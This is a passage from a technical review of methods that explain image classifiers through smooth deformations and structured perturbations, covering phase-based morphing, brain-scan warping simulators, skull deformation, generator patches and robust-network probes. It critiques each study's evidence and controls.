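Contrast probes compare groups of models. It is more common to ask how a single classifier separates two classes, for example why it labels one brain scan healthy and another diseased. Three methods show this by deforming the shapes in an image so that the classifier's output shifts towards the other class. The first amplifies a single gradient, the second trains a network to produce warps, and the third optimizes a separate warp for each image.

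### Why phase encodes position

In *Through a Steerable Lens*, Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani and colleagues (2025) start from the gradient of a target class, which gives the small change to an image that most raises the classifier's score for that class. The change is too faint to see, and multiplying it by a large number tends to produce noise. They instead borrow a technique from video processing that exaggerates tiny movements to make them visible.

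A wave along a row of pixels has the form A cos(2πx/λ − φ), where λ is the wavelength, A is the amplitude, or strength, and φ is the phase, which sets where the crests lie. Adding Δ to the phase moves the wave by λΔ/(2π). If the wavelength is 8 pixels, adding a quarter-turn (π/2) moves the wave by 2 pixels without changing its contrast.

Waves that span the whole frame are only useful for moving the whole image. To move one part of it, Mahdisoltani and colleagues use the complex steerable pyramid, which represents an image as a sum of short wave packets. Each packet has a position, a scale, an orientation, and a complex number that gives its amplitude and phase.

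A phase shift slides the wave inside a packet but leaves the packet's window in place, so the movement can't go far. Wadhwa, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Phase-Based Video Motion Processing*, put the limit at about a quarter of a wavelength for the standard pyramid, so coarse packets can move further than fine ones. At the limit, a bright point keeps roughly 61% of its strength, and beyond it features blur or split. Wadhwa, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Eulerian Video Magnification and Analysis*, show a smooth bump splitting for this reason when they amplify its motion too much.

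### Extrapolating one gradient

The algorithm decomposes the image, then computes how an objective that favours the target class changes with each packet's amplitude and phase. With g_A and g_Φ for these two derivatives, a gradient step of size α shifts the phase by

ΔΦ = arg(1 + (α/2) g_A/A + j(α/2) g_Φ/A²),

where arg is the angle of a complex number and j is the imaginary unit. The step would also change the amplitude, but Mahdisoltani and colleagues discard that part. They set the phase in frame k of a sequence to Φ₀ + kΔΦ, keep every amplitude at its original value, and rebuild the image. They compute the gradient only once, so the sequence extends the classifier's response at the original image and does not follow the gradient as the image changes.

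The extrapolation moves packets at different rates. A phase change moves a coefficient in proportion to its amplitude, so g_Φ is proportional to A and the last term in the formula grows as 1/A. Suppose g_A is zero and the last term is 0.1 for a packet with amplitude 1. An equally influential packet with amplitude 0.1 then has a last term of 1. Their phases shift by about 0.10 and 0.79 radians per frame, so after eight frames the strong packet has shifted by 0.8 radians and the weak one has gone through a full turn. Each weak packet contributes little to the picture, but there may be many of them. Wadhwa and colleagues smooth the phases with weights based on amplitude, because phase means little where amplitude is low, but Mahdisoltani and colleagues describe no such step.

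The experiments use small convolutional networks and, in most cases, a pyramid with three scales and four orientations. The simplest dataset has 64 × 64 images of a white disk slightly above, below, left or right of the centre, and the classifier predicts the direction. In the resulting sequences, the disk drifts towards the target position. On MNIST, a 3 becomes an 8 as its openings close, and a 5 becomes a 6 as a loop forms at the bottom. On FER2013, a dataset of facial expression photographs, the classifier separates sad faces from happy ones. The deformations turn the corners of the mouth up or down and make smile lines appear or fade.

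As with Hauberg and colleagues' open-topped 8s, no smooth invertible warp could close the openings of a 3. The packets move separately, and their sum can join strokes that were apart, so a sequence may look like a deformation even though no single displacement field produces it. The method therefore has more freedom than the warps described so far, but it guarantees less about what kind of change a viewer is seeing.

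Mahdisoltani and colleagues report that gradient ascent on pixels often adds noise or brightens or darkens the whole image. Phase extrapolation with the ordinary Fourier transform, whose waves span the frame, tends to shift or blur the whole digit. They made both comparisons by eye and print examples only for the Fourier version. They also used the plainest form of pixel ascent, without the smoothing described in earlier sections. The digit sequences are easier to read than adversarial noise, but they did not measure how much easier, or how faithfully the sequences represent the classifier, and leave both measurements to future work.

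### The distorted disk

The disk does not stay round as it moves. Mahdisoltani and colleagues call this distortion "a feature, not an artifact". They argue that the gradient indicates where the white mass should go but does not favour a circular outline, so the distortion shows that the classifier relies on the centre of mass and ignores the exact contour.

The first half of this claim is reasonable, since the disk moves in the direction that defines the target class. The second half doesn't follow, because the method would distort the disk whatever features the classifier relied on. If the pyramid's three scales have wavelengths of 4, 8 and 16 pixels, the quarter-wavelength limits on movement are 1, 2 and 4 pixels. A 5-pixel move exceeds all three, so the disk would blur and break up even if someone set the phase shifts by hand. The pyramid also stores the image's coarsest brightness variations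 in a separate real-valued layer, which has no phase to shift. Unless the software treats this layer specially, some of the disk's brightness stays in place when its edges move. The analyst's decision to discard the amplitude changes could distort the disk further.

Two controls would separate the explanations. The first would shift the phases for a known movement of the disk, without the classifier, and measure how much distortion appears. The second would squash or blur a disk without moving its centre and check whether the classifier's scores stay the same. Every training image contained a round disk, so the training gives no direct evidence about how the network treats other shapes.

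The centre of mass is also only one of several rules that fit. A classifier that subtracts the number of white pixels on the left from the number on the right would push a disk to the right too. Once a round disk is wholly to the right of the centre, moving it further out changes its centre of mass but not this difference. Testing round disks at several distances from the centre would distinguish the two rules without phase extrapolation.

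Researchers who magnify motion in videos can check their results against real motion. Wadhwa and colleagues struck a metal structure so that it vibrated by 0.1 pixels, magnified the movement 50 times, and found that the result looked much like a real 5-pixel vibration from a harder blow. The check matters because too much smoothing can turn even random noise into plausible motion, as Wadhwa and colleagues warn in the later article. A classifier's gradient can't be checked this way because there is no real movement to film. The nearest equivalent would be to test the method on a classifier whose rule the researchers had built in themselves.

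### A network that warps brain scans

*Going Beyond Saliency Maps* (Liu, Adeli and colleagues, 2021) explains classifiers of brain scans. A saliency map may highlight a region that matters to a diagnosis, but doesn't show whether the tissue there has shrunk or swollen. Liu and colleagues therefore train two simulators, one that changes a healthy person's scan to look diseased and one that does the reverse. Each simulator takes a three-dimensional scan and outputs a displacement field that warps it.

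The simulators learn from three losses. The logit loss uses the classifier's raw score P, which is positive for "diseased" and negative for "healthy". For a healthy scan X and its warped version X̂, the loss is

max(P(X) − P(X̂), −δ),

so it rewards raising the score until the rise reaches δ, which is 12.5 in the brain experiments. For diseased scans the signs are reversed. The cycle loss applies one simulator and then the other, and penalizes any difference from the original scan. The smoothness loss adds up the squared first derivatives of the displacement field.

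Cross-entropy, a more familiar choice for the first loss, pushes every scan into the opposite class. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the simulated scans ended up with nearly the same score whatever their original scores were. The logit loss largely preserves the order of the scores. For example, two patients' scores of 2 and 15 would move to about −10.5 and 2.5, so the second patient would still look more severely affected than the first.

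The cycle loss discourages changes that the second simulator can't undo. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that it guarantees the simulators won't change information unrelated to the disease, but it doesn't. If one simulator also moved every brain two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to the left and the other moved it back, the cycle loss would be close to zero. The smoothness loss would be zero too, because the shift is uniform.

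A single network serves as both simulators. Each of its filters is a weighted mixture of three filters, with weights that depend on the scan and on whether the task is to add or remove disease. In a synthetic test, this version recovered the difference between two groups more accurately than one with separate encoders and ordinary filters.

That test used 32 × 32 images with four bright blobs. The groups differed only in the brightness of two of the blobs, which ranged from 1 to 5 in one group and from 4 to 8 in the other. If both blobs in an image share the same brightness, as the description suggests, a quarter of each group falls in the overlap and no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 87.5%. The trained classifier reached 87.5%, so it had evidently learned the right pattern, and the simulator's output matched that pattern better than four gradient-based maps did. But the simulator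 changed pixel values directly in this test, and Liu and colleagues never tested the warping version on data where they knew the true difference between the groups.

### Checking the warps against anatomy

For Alzheimer's disease, Liu and colleagues used 1,344 scans of 229 healthy people and 185 patients from the public ADNI collection. Their classifier was 88% accurate on people it had not seen. When the simulator added the disease pattern to a healthy scan, the fluid-filled spaces grew and the brain tissue shrank, consistent with other studies of the disease. Maps of the warp's Jacobian determinant show the percentage by which each area expanded or shrank in volume. Grad-CAM's maps were too smooth to locate structures, and those of the other gradient methods were noisy. But Liu and colleagues trained the simulators on all the subjects, including those used to test the classifier, so these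 images don't show how well the warps generalize to new people.

For alcohol dependence, the classifier was 76.2% accurate on a dataset of 1,225 scans. The warps showed the strongest shrinkage in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Liu and colleagues then measured grey matter volume in four regions there, adjusting for age and sex. All four volumes differed between patients and controls (p < 0.001).

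This confirms that the warps point to a real difference between the groups, but not that the classifier uses it, because a classifier can ignore many of the ways two groups differ. Liu and colleagues report no measurements for regions where the warps showed little change. If those regions had shrunk just as much, the agreement in the orbitofrontal cortex would mean little.

A warp can also make an image-processing artifact look like anatomy. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on other ADNI scans, with and without skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything outside the brain. They also reduced some scans to black and white, which keeps outlines but removes shades of grey.

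| Scans used for training and testing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole head, greyscale | 71.1% |
| Brain only, greyscale | 81.6% |
| Brain only, black and white (three thresholds) | 78.1% to 81.6% |

Shape alone was therefore nearly sufficient, which is encouraging for explaining such classifiers with warps. But maps of the regions relevant to the networks' decisions highlighted the brain's outer contour, which skull-stripping makes much sharper. Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut. That may be harsh, because the contour also moves when a brain shrinks. However, it depends on the masking software too, and Liu and colleagues' scans were also skull-stripped. A warp that pulls the contour inwards looks like tissue loss whether the classifier responds to lost tissue or to how the software drew the edge.

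### One warp per skull and several classifiers

Friedrich and colleagues developed AutoFFS to help surgeons plan facial feminization, so they cared more about producing a plausible skull of the other sex than about explaining one classifier. They extracted the bone from head scans of 444 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that doesn't affect the skull. They then trained eight networks to classify skulls by sex from the front half, and these were 82% to 94% accurate on test scans.

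Six of these networks guide the deformation. AutoFFS also applies them to a mirror image of the skull to encourage symmetry, which gives twelve scores. It combines them into a soft minimum,

−τ log Σ exp(−score/τ),

and adjusts the control points until this exceeds a margin of 4.5. With τ = 1 and only three scores of 5, 3 and −1, the soft minimum is −1.02, and about 98% of the gradient comes from the least convinced network. The optimizer therefore can't succeed by exploiting one network's weakness while another remains unmoved.

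Friedrich and colleagues reserved the other two networks for evaluation. These networks assigned the target sex to every test skull deformed using the ensemble, but to only about 71% when a single network guided the deformation. The ensemble thus produces changes that other classifiers also recognize, as intended. This is a disadvantage for explaining one particular classifier, because a deformation that changes the output of its own network but fails on others may contain exactly what is peculiar to that network.

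When Friedrich and colleagues removed the derivative penalties and the grid of control points together, the deformations became noise-like patterns. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the grid alone would have prevented this.

Most of the movement was in the chin, brow ridges, forehead and cheekbones, where anthropologists also find differences between the sexes. Friedrich and colleagues say they built in no anatomical knowledge, but they fixed the back half of the volume in place and chose the optimization settings by judging which results looked anatomically plausible. The plausibility of the results is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen the settings another way.

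In the features of a network that was not used to guide the deformation, the distance between the groups of real male and real female skulls was 56.8. Feminized skulls were 10.3 from real female ones, and masculinized skulls were 11.0 from real male ones, compared with less than 1 between random halves of the same sex. The deformed skulls had moved most of the way to the target sex, but as a group they could still be distinguished from real ones. This network had learned the same task from the same scans as the six that guided the deformation, so it may be insensitive to the same differences.

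The most independent evidence comes from 11 people who judged the sex of 80 skulls, half of them deformed. They were right about 81% of the real skulls and saw the intended sex in 63% of the deformed ones. They also changed their answers more often when they saw a deformed skull again than when they saw a real one again. So people perceive much of the change, but the deformations work far less reliably on them than on the classifiers, where the success rate was 100%.

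### What each method learns

| Method | Chosen in advance | Learned or optimized | Work for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-based extrapolation | The steerable pyramid | Nothing beyond the classifier | One gradient |
| Warping-field simulators | Form of the losses and the network | A generator trained on many scans | One pass through the generator |
| AutoFFS | Control points and penalties | One displacement field per skull | 100 optimization steps |

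The fixed transform adds the least of its own to the result because it isn't trained on data. But the result depends on a single gradient at one image, which is extrapolated well past the range where it is accurate.

A generator trained on scans from hundreds of people, like a single field shared across images, is less likely to exploit the oddities of one scan. But the generator is a second trained network and can add its own biases. If a warp looks like typical atrophy, the classifier may require that pattern, or the generator may have learned one average pattern that works well enough for everyone. Training several generators from different starting weights and comparing their warps would help distinguish these explanations.

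Optimizing a field for each image carries the greatest risk of finding a quirk of that image. AutoFFS limits this risk with a coarse grid, penalties and an ensemble, but these also determine much of how the final skull looks.

### Differences that appear only as shape

The two warping methods can show a difference between classes only as a change of shape, even where the classifier uses brightness or texture. This failure is hard to notice because the optimizer usually finds some movement that changes the score as intended.

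The bright blobs from the synthetic test show how this can happen. Suppose a classifier adds up the brightness of a blob, and blobs in the second group are twice as bright as those in the first. A warp can't make the peak brighter, but it can widen the blob by a factor of 1.41 in each direction, which doubles its area and therefore its total brightness. The score changes as required, and a viewer concludes that the second group has larger blobs, even though all the blobs are the same size. Liu and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the warp when the groups differed in brightness, but researchers who don't know how their groups differ can't make that choice in advance.

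Phase extrapolation has a related problem with colour. Mahdisoltani and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits and trained a classifier that treated each combination of digit and colour as its own class. When they morphed both digit and colour, the method typically added a diffuse blob of the target colour that could spill outside the digit's outline, but the classifier's confidence in the target class still rose. When colour was irrelevant to the class, the colours hardly changed and the digits morphed normally.

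How much this limit matters depends on the images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured the accuracy that remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With a modern training recipe, it kept 62% after shuffling. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to the well-known claim that they prefer texture.

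By Burgert and colleagues' measures, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so part of the gap between 80% and 28% may reflect shuffling being the stronger intervention. Their results across fields are more relevant to warps. Models for ordinary photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images gave more weight to colour, and models for satellite and aerial images gave more weight to texture. A shape-only explanation of a classifier for aerial images could therefore be clear and smooth but miss most of what the classifier relies on.

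One remedy is to let a simulator change brightness as well as position and see which it uses. Liu and colleagues mention this extension for brain lesions. Friedrich and colleagues largely avoid the problem by giving their classifiers only the extracted bone, which leaves no differences in brightness to use. However, their control points are about eight voxels apart across the face. If a classifier relied on the fine roughness of the bone surface, which is also a kind of shape, such a coarse grid could hardly reproduce it.

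## Whether structured perturbations explain models better

Smooth deformation is one of several ways to make perturbations easier to understand. Researchers have also produced perturbations with an image generator, penalized changes inside the network, accumulated pixel changes over many photographs, and taken perturbations from robust networks. They all claim that the results explain more than adversarial noise does, but they judge success by different standards.

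### Four tests of interpretability

A perturbation passes a description test if people who had no part in making it can say what it changes. Berardino and colleagues' thresholds measure how strong a distortion must be for people to notice it, which isn't enough to pass this test, because a person can notice grain in a sky without being able to say what it means.

A prediction test uses only the description of what a morph changes. If a morph suggests that closing the lower loop of a 5 makes a classifier answer 6, someone should be able to close the loop on new 5s with a pen and get the same answer. This is a stricter test than applying the same displacement field to new images, because the field may work through a change that the description leaves out.

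A transfer test applies the perturbation to other models. If the perturbation doesn't have the same effect on them, that is evidence against a claim about a whole group of models, but it is the expected result for a probe that finds a quirk of one network.

The last requirement is that the result depends on the model, not just the method. A random smooth warp, made without any model, may also move an ear to the left, so a deformation could be readable only because the analyst required it to be smooth. One could check this by running the same method on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, and having people judge both sets of results without knowing which is which. If they could describe 80% of the probes from the trained network and 75% of those from the untrained one, nearly all the readability would come from the method.

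A control with an untrained network should target a change in the network's representation or in an arbitrary output, because its class scores are meaningless. For contrast probes, an analyst could compute the contrast directions between untrained ResNets and untrained transformers. If these matched the directions from trained networks, the probes would reflect the architectures rather than what the networks had learned. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani permuted labels to show that their separation depends on how they group the models, but none of their three controls uses an untrained network. Fong and colleagues randomized a network's weights to check their smooth masks, and a study of penalized pixel changes, described below, also used randomized weights as a check.

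### Patches from an image generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a photograph-like picture through a series of layers. Their algorithm adjusts the activations inside the generator rather than the pixels. In the most successful version, the generator draws a square patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph and makes a ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label.

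The algorithm minimizes the classification loss for the wrong label plus a roughness penalty, averaged over random photographs, patch positions and distortions such as blur and rotation. A patch that exploits the details of one photograph therefore does badly. Optional terms reward patches that look realistic and resemble a specific class other than the target. One patch for the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane, although its colours and markings also suggested a pufferfish.

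For comparison, the researchers optimized patches pixel by pixel, using the same roughness penalty, distortions and starting pictures. These patches had finer patterns and less coherent objects, and were the least effective of the seven versions tested. The roughness penalty alone was therefore not enough to produce coherent objects.

However, BigGAN was trained on photographs, so it would probably generate object-like patches for an untrained network too. Casper and colleagues did not test an untrained network as a control. They also judged the patches' appearance themselves and used another network's confidence as a stand-in for human judgement, rather than asking other people to describe the patches.

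Some patches transferred between networks. When the researchers optimized patches against seven other networks and tested them on the ResNet-50, many failed, but a sizable fraction gave the target class an average confidence above 0.1. A small natural photograph of the target class, pasted in the same way, gave an average of only 0.0024. The ten best patches from a separate set, optimized directly against the ResNet-50, still worked when printed. Photographed beside nine everyday objects, they produced an average confidence of 0.31.

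### Pasting in natural objects

Casper and colleagues also used their patches to predict which objects would fool the network. The patches that made it mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers guessed that a natural object with coloured circles would have the same effect. When they pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Similarly, they used patches with blue in them to find a blue object that made the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones.

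This is good evidence that the description captures something the network uses, because the pasted picture contains none of the generator's hidden patterns. The researchers also tried a common alternative, synthesizing images that strongly activate the output for a class. The images for "fly" contained little resembling a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". The patches may have been more informative because the algorithm optimized them on photographs of the original class. They show what makes this network mistake a bee for a fly, which can differ from what a typical fly looks like.

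The test could be stricter. For most attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and reported the six photographs out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most. If an irrelevant object had a 10% chance of producing some striking examples, at least one of ten objects would do so about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The researchers call the evaluation a proof of concept. A stricter version would choose the object in advance, paste it into all 50 photographs, and compare it with unrelated objects of the same size, which also cover part of the bee.

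Smooth deformations need a comparable test, which Liu and colleagues' check of their warps against anatomy does not provide.

### Penalizing changes inside the network

A deep network can amplify a small change at every layer. If each of 16 layers multiplied the change by 1.5, it would be more than 650 times larger at the end. Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, suspected that adversarial perturbations exploit this growth, which would explain why they spread over the background instead of changing the object. They look for an altered image x′ that minimizes

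(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the original class's margin over the other classes, and T is a negative target, so the first term pushes the network's output toward a different class. The last term keeps the pixel changes small. The middle term, which is new, adds up the squared changes in the activations f_l at a chosen set of layers.

Suppose two perturbations lower the margin equally. The first has a squared pixel change of 1 and a squared activation change of 100, while the second has 4 and 10. A search that minimizes only the squared pixel change picks the first. Adding the two changes with equal weights gives totals of 101 and 14, so a search that minimizes this sum picks the second.

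Elliott and colleagues blur the size of the resulting pixel changes to make a map of where the image changed. They compared the maps with and without the middle term:

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error in locating the object (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Average score as the highlighted pixels are deleted (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average score as the highlighted pixels are restored (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
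| Highest point of the map falls on the object | 81.2% | 85.1% |

The penalty helped on every measure, but other methods still did better on some, including the extremal perturbations described earlier, which scored 88.0% on the last measure. The localization figures may also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose which layers to penalize using the first 1,000 validation photographs and then tested on the first 2,000.

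People can't see the perturbations, so they can read only the map. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but not to what kind of change. For example, a map centred on a butterfly doesn't show whether the wing's outline, colour or pattern matters, whereas a deformation at least specifies a movement. The deletion test checks a prediction about the network, but on the same image used to produce the map.

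To check whether their maps depend on the model, Elliott and colleagues reset the network's layers to untrained values, starting with the last and working backwards. The highlighted area spread from the relevant object to other objects and textured regions, and had mostly disappeared by the time they reached the earliest layers. The maps therefore depend on what the network has learned, though the researchers tested only one network on three photographs and judged the results by eye.

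### Recognizable patterns from free pixels

Free pixel changes can also be readable. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues let every pixel vary independently and still obtained object-like patterns from networks with ordinary training.

They looked for a single pattern that makes a network give the same chosen label to many photographs. Each search used 256 random photographs, none from the target class in the main examples. At every step, the algorithm averaged the gradients for a small batch of photographs, giving extra weight to one "seed" photograph. It then updated the pattern and scaled it back if its L2 size exceeded 10. The search continued until the average probability of the target label reached 0.8.

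Averaging helps because it reduces what is peculiar to each photograph. Suppose each photograph's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 4. On a single photograph, the unrelated part hides the shared one. Averaging over 256 photographs shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of 16, to about 0.25, and leaves the shared part at 1. This method finds recognizable shapes by averaging over photographs, whereas the study of human-identifiable features described earlier averaged over networks.

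Every 50 rounds, up to 300 rounds, a second step cleans up the pattern. The algorithm passes the pattern through the network's convolutional layers, finds the regions that produce the strongest activity, multiplies the pattern by 5 there and sets it to zero elsewhere. The published patterns for labels such as "nail" and "centipede" contain shapes that fit the label, and different seeds give different versions. VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 produced similar patterns.

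Jalwana and colleagues conclude that this greatly weakens the claim that standard networks represent images in a way foreign to people. Their pictures are evidence against the claim that pixel perturbations are inherently unreadable. But knowing the label makes a shape easier to see, and they did not ask people to name the patterns without being told the label. They also report that other networks recognize the patterns with high confidence, but give no figures. They say the clean-up step relies only on the network, but it still favours patterns concentrated in a few regions. Running the whole procedure on an untrained network would be a useful check.

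### Noise that comes from the model

The noise in ordinary adversarial perturbations may come from the models rather than from the freedom to change each pixel. A network that relies on non-robust features will respond most to patterns that people can't interpret, so an accurate probe will look like noise. If so, smoothing the probe hides a problem that changing the network's training can remove.

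Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) provide the best evidence for this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They perturbed photographs using four versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and three with different strengths of adversarial training, and kept the algorithm and the limits on L2 size the same for all four. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

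At a limit of 30, perturbations from one of the robust networks changed what people saw in about 90% of cases. Those from the standard network had almost no effect. When the robust network's perturbations were designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real image of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect.

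The perturbations were visible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 30 over 150,528 values is a root-mean-square change of about 0.08, or 20 of the usual 255 brightness levels. But random noise of that size doesn't normally stop people recognizing an object, and the standard network's perturbations had the same limit, so size can't explain why people responded so differently to the two kinds of perturbation. Using the same limit fills a gap in the comparison by McNeal and Ratan Murty, whose readable images came from robust networks with larger perturbations.

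The result also held for other starting images. People chose the target category 51% of the time for photographs from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. But people needed about twice as much perturbation as a second robust network to be affected equally, so even robust networks don't match human sensitivity exactly.

Recognizing a category is also easier than describing what changed. A perturbation that turns a frog into a dog may add a muzzle, fur and ears together, and a person who answers "dog" has not identified which of them the network's classification depended on. Gaziv and colleagues studied human perception and had no reason to separate these properties.

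McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar difference in models of brain responses. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust ones to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The models predicted the responses about equally well, but the pixel changes that most affected the standard ones had almost nothing in common from one model to the next. For a brain area that responds to scenes, the changes that raised the robust networks' predicted response turned people in the picture into parts of the background, and those that lowered it blurred or erased parts of the scene. The researchers have yet to test these predictions on brains.

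The robust networks' sensitive directions overlapped more with each other than the standard networks' did, but the robust networks were all ResNet-50s, while the standard ones had many different architectures. Some of the extra overlap and transfer may therefore come from the shared architecture. Gaziv and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because all their networks had the same architecture.

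Training clearly affects how readable a perturbation is, but Jalwana and colleagues' patterns suggest that it isn't the only cause of the noise. Their networks had standard training, yet recognizable shapes emerged after averaging over many photographs. A plausible explanation is that a standard network's response to a single photograph mixes class-related shapes with many details specific to that photograph, and both averaging and robust training reduce those details.

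Switching to a robust network also changes which model the probe explains. If a hospital uses a standard classifier, a readable perturbation from a robust one may show a feature that the hospital's classifier hardly relies on. Researchers can at least compute deformations, masks and averaged patterns for the classifier in use.

### Measuring change at different depths

Most of the studies so far measure the size of a perturbation only in the image, although Elliott and colleagues also penalize changes inside the network. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method Tausani and Muratore used, can measure it at any layer. It searches for images that leave a unit's response unchanged by maximizing their distance from a reference image at an earlier layer (the stretch) while keeping the unit's response as close as possible to its original value (the squeeze). Reversing the two goals gives an adversarial search,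 which changes the unit's response as much as possible while keeping the earlier layer's activity nearly the same.

An image generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, a search algorithm tries 50 codes, ranks the pictures and uses the best 30% to choose the next codes. It needs only the network's responses, not its gradients, so researchers could also use it on neurons in a living brain.

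The ranking avoids choosing a weight for each goal. Suppose three pictures lie 200, 250 and 180 units from the reference and lower the unit's response by 5%, 30% and 10%. The picture at 200 beats the one at 180 on both goals. The pictures at 200 and 250 are each better on one goal, so they share the top rank. When searching for pictures that leave the response unchanged, the algorithm breaks this tie in favor of the one that better preserves the response, which here is the picture at 200.

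Tausani and Muratore applied this to 77 output units of a robust ResNet-50, each of which responds to one class. When they stretched the pixels, the pictures were further from the reference than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other, yet the units kept about two-thirds of their response. Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference changed the pixels less, but the most extreme of these transformations reduced the response more. Tests with a few standard transformations can therefore miss many of the changes a network ignores.

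They then asked 25 people to sort such pictures into 12 categories. The pictures came from a standard and a robust ResNet-50, with the stretch applied to the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer. People recognized the robust network's pictures more often at every depth, but the advantage shrank as the stretch moved deeper, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognize and the standard network's became easier. The pattern was the same when other robust networks classified the pictures.

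The generator affects how natural all these pictures look. Images optimized to excite a standard network's units usually contain fine, noise-like patterns, but these pictures didn't, and Tausani and Muratore attribute this to the generator. Both networks used the same generator, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it may make the standard network look closer to human vision than it is.

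Incomplete searches could also have affected the trend in the standard network. In the main runs on the 77 units, which were separate from the test with people, 87% of the standard network's searches hit the 500-round limit when stretching pixels, compared with 6% when stretching the deep layer. The pixel-level pictures may therefore have been harder to recognize partly because they excited the unit less. This can't explain the robust network's trend, because its pictures became harder to recognize with depth even though its share of incomplete searches fell from 63% to 21%.

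The pattern also doesn't hold for every network. The robust network in the human test was adversarially trained with an L2 limit. With an L-infinity limit, the pictures stayed recognizable to other networks at every depth or became more recognizable. For a vision transformer, pictures from the middle and deep layers were easier to recognize than those made by changing pixels.

These results qualify the claim that robust networks see more like people do, because the size of their advantage depends on where one measures change. The same could be true of smooth deformations, since two warps with equal displacement may change a middle layer by very different amounts. A study that matched warps by that change instead of by displacement might rank them differently.

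### Comparing the probes

In the table below, "not run with people" means the researchers judged the appearance themselves. The last column includes any check that the result changes with the model, such as comparing standard and robust networks.

| Probe | Description | Prediction from the description | Transfer | Dependence on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator patches (Casper and colleagues) | Not run with people | Passed in selected cases | Partly passed | Not run |
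| Penalized pixel changes (Elliott and colleagues) | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed on three images |
| Accumulated pixel patterns (Jalwana and colleagues) | Not run with people | Not run | Reported without figures | Not run |
| Pixel changes from a standard network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Failed | Not run | Passed for a similar network, failed for people | Passed |
| Pixel changes from a robust network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Passed for naming the category | Not run | Passed for a similar network and people | Passed |
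| Probes of brain-response models, robust networks (McNeal and Ratan Murty) | Not run with people | Not run | Partly passed | Passed |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze (Tausani and Muratore) | Passed for naming the category, mainly with robust networks | Not run | Partly passed | Passed |
| Contrast deformations (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani) | Not run | Not run | Passed | Passed with permuted labels |
| Phase-based morphs (Mahdisoltani and colleagues) | Not run with people | Not run | Not reported | Partly passed |

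The entry for phase-based morphs is based on the coloured digits, which changed colour noticeably only when the classifier had learned to use colour. The contrast deformations have the most careful test of transfer to new networks. Among deformations, Friedrich and colleagues' skull warps come closest to passing a description test, because people often saw the intended sex. However, this too tests recognition of a category.

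The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different networks, images and perturbation sizes. A direct comparison would apply free pixel patterns, generator patches and smooth deformations to the same standard, robust and untrained networks. For the trained networks, researchers would scale each perturbation to lower the correct class's margin by the same amount. One group of people would describe the changes, and a second group would use only those descriptions to edit new photographs. Each method's score would be how often these edits changed the network's output as predicted, compared with edits based on descriptions of random perturbations from the same family.

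Smooth deformations would be easier to analyse in such a study. An analyst can halve, double or reverse a movement, or restrict it to one part of the image, to find out which part of the description matters. This is harder with a generator patch because it introduces a whole object, with its own colours, textures and outline. But a patch can reveal dependences that no deformation could. For example, moving the parts of a bee would never have produced the coloured circles that led Casper and colleagues to the traffic light.
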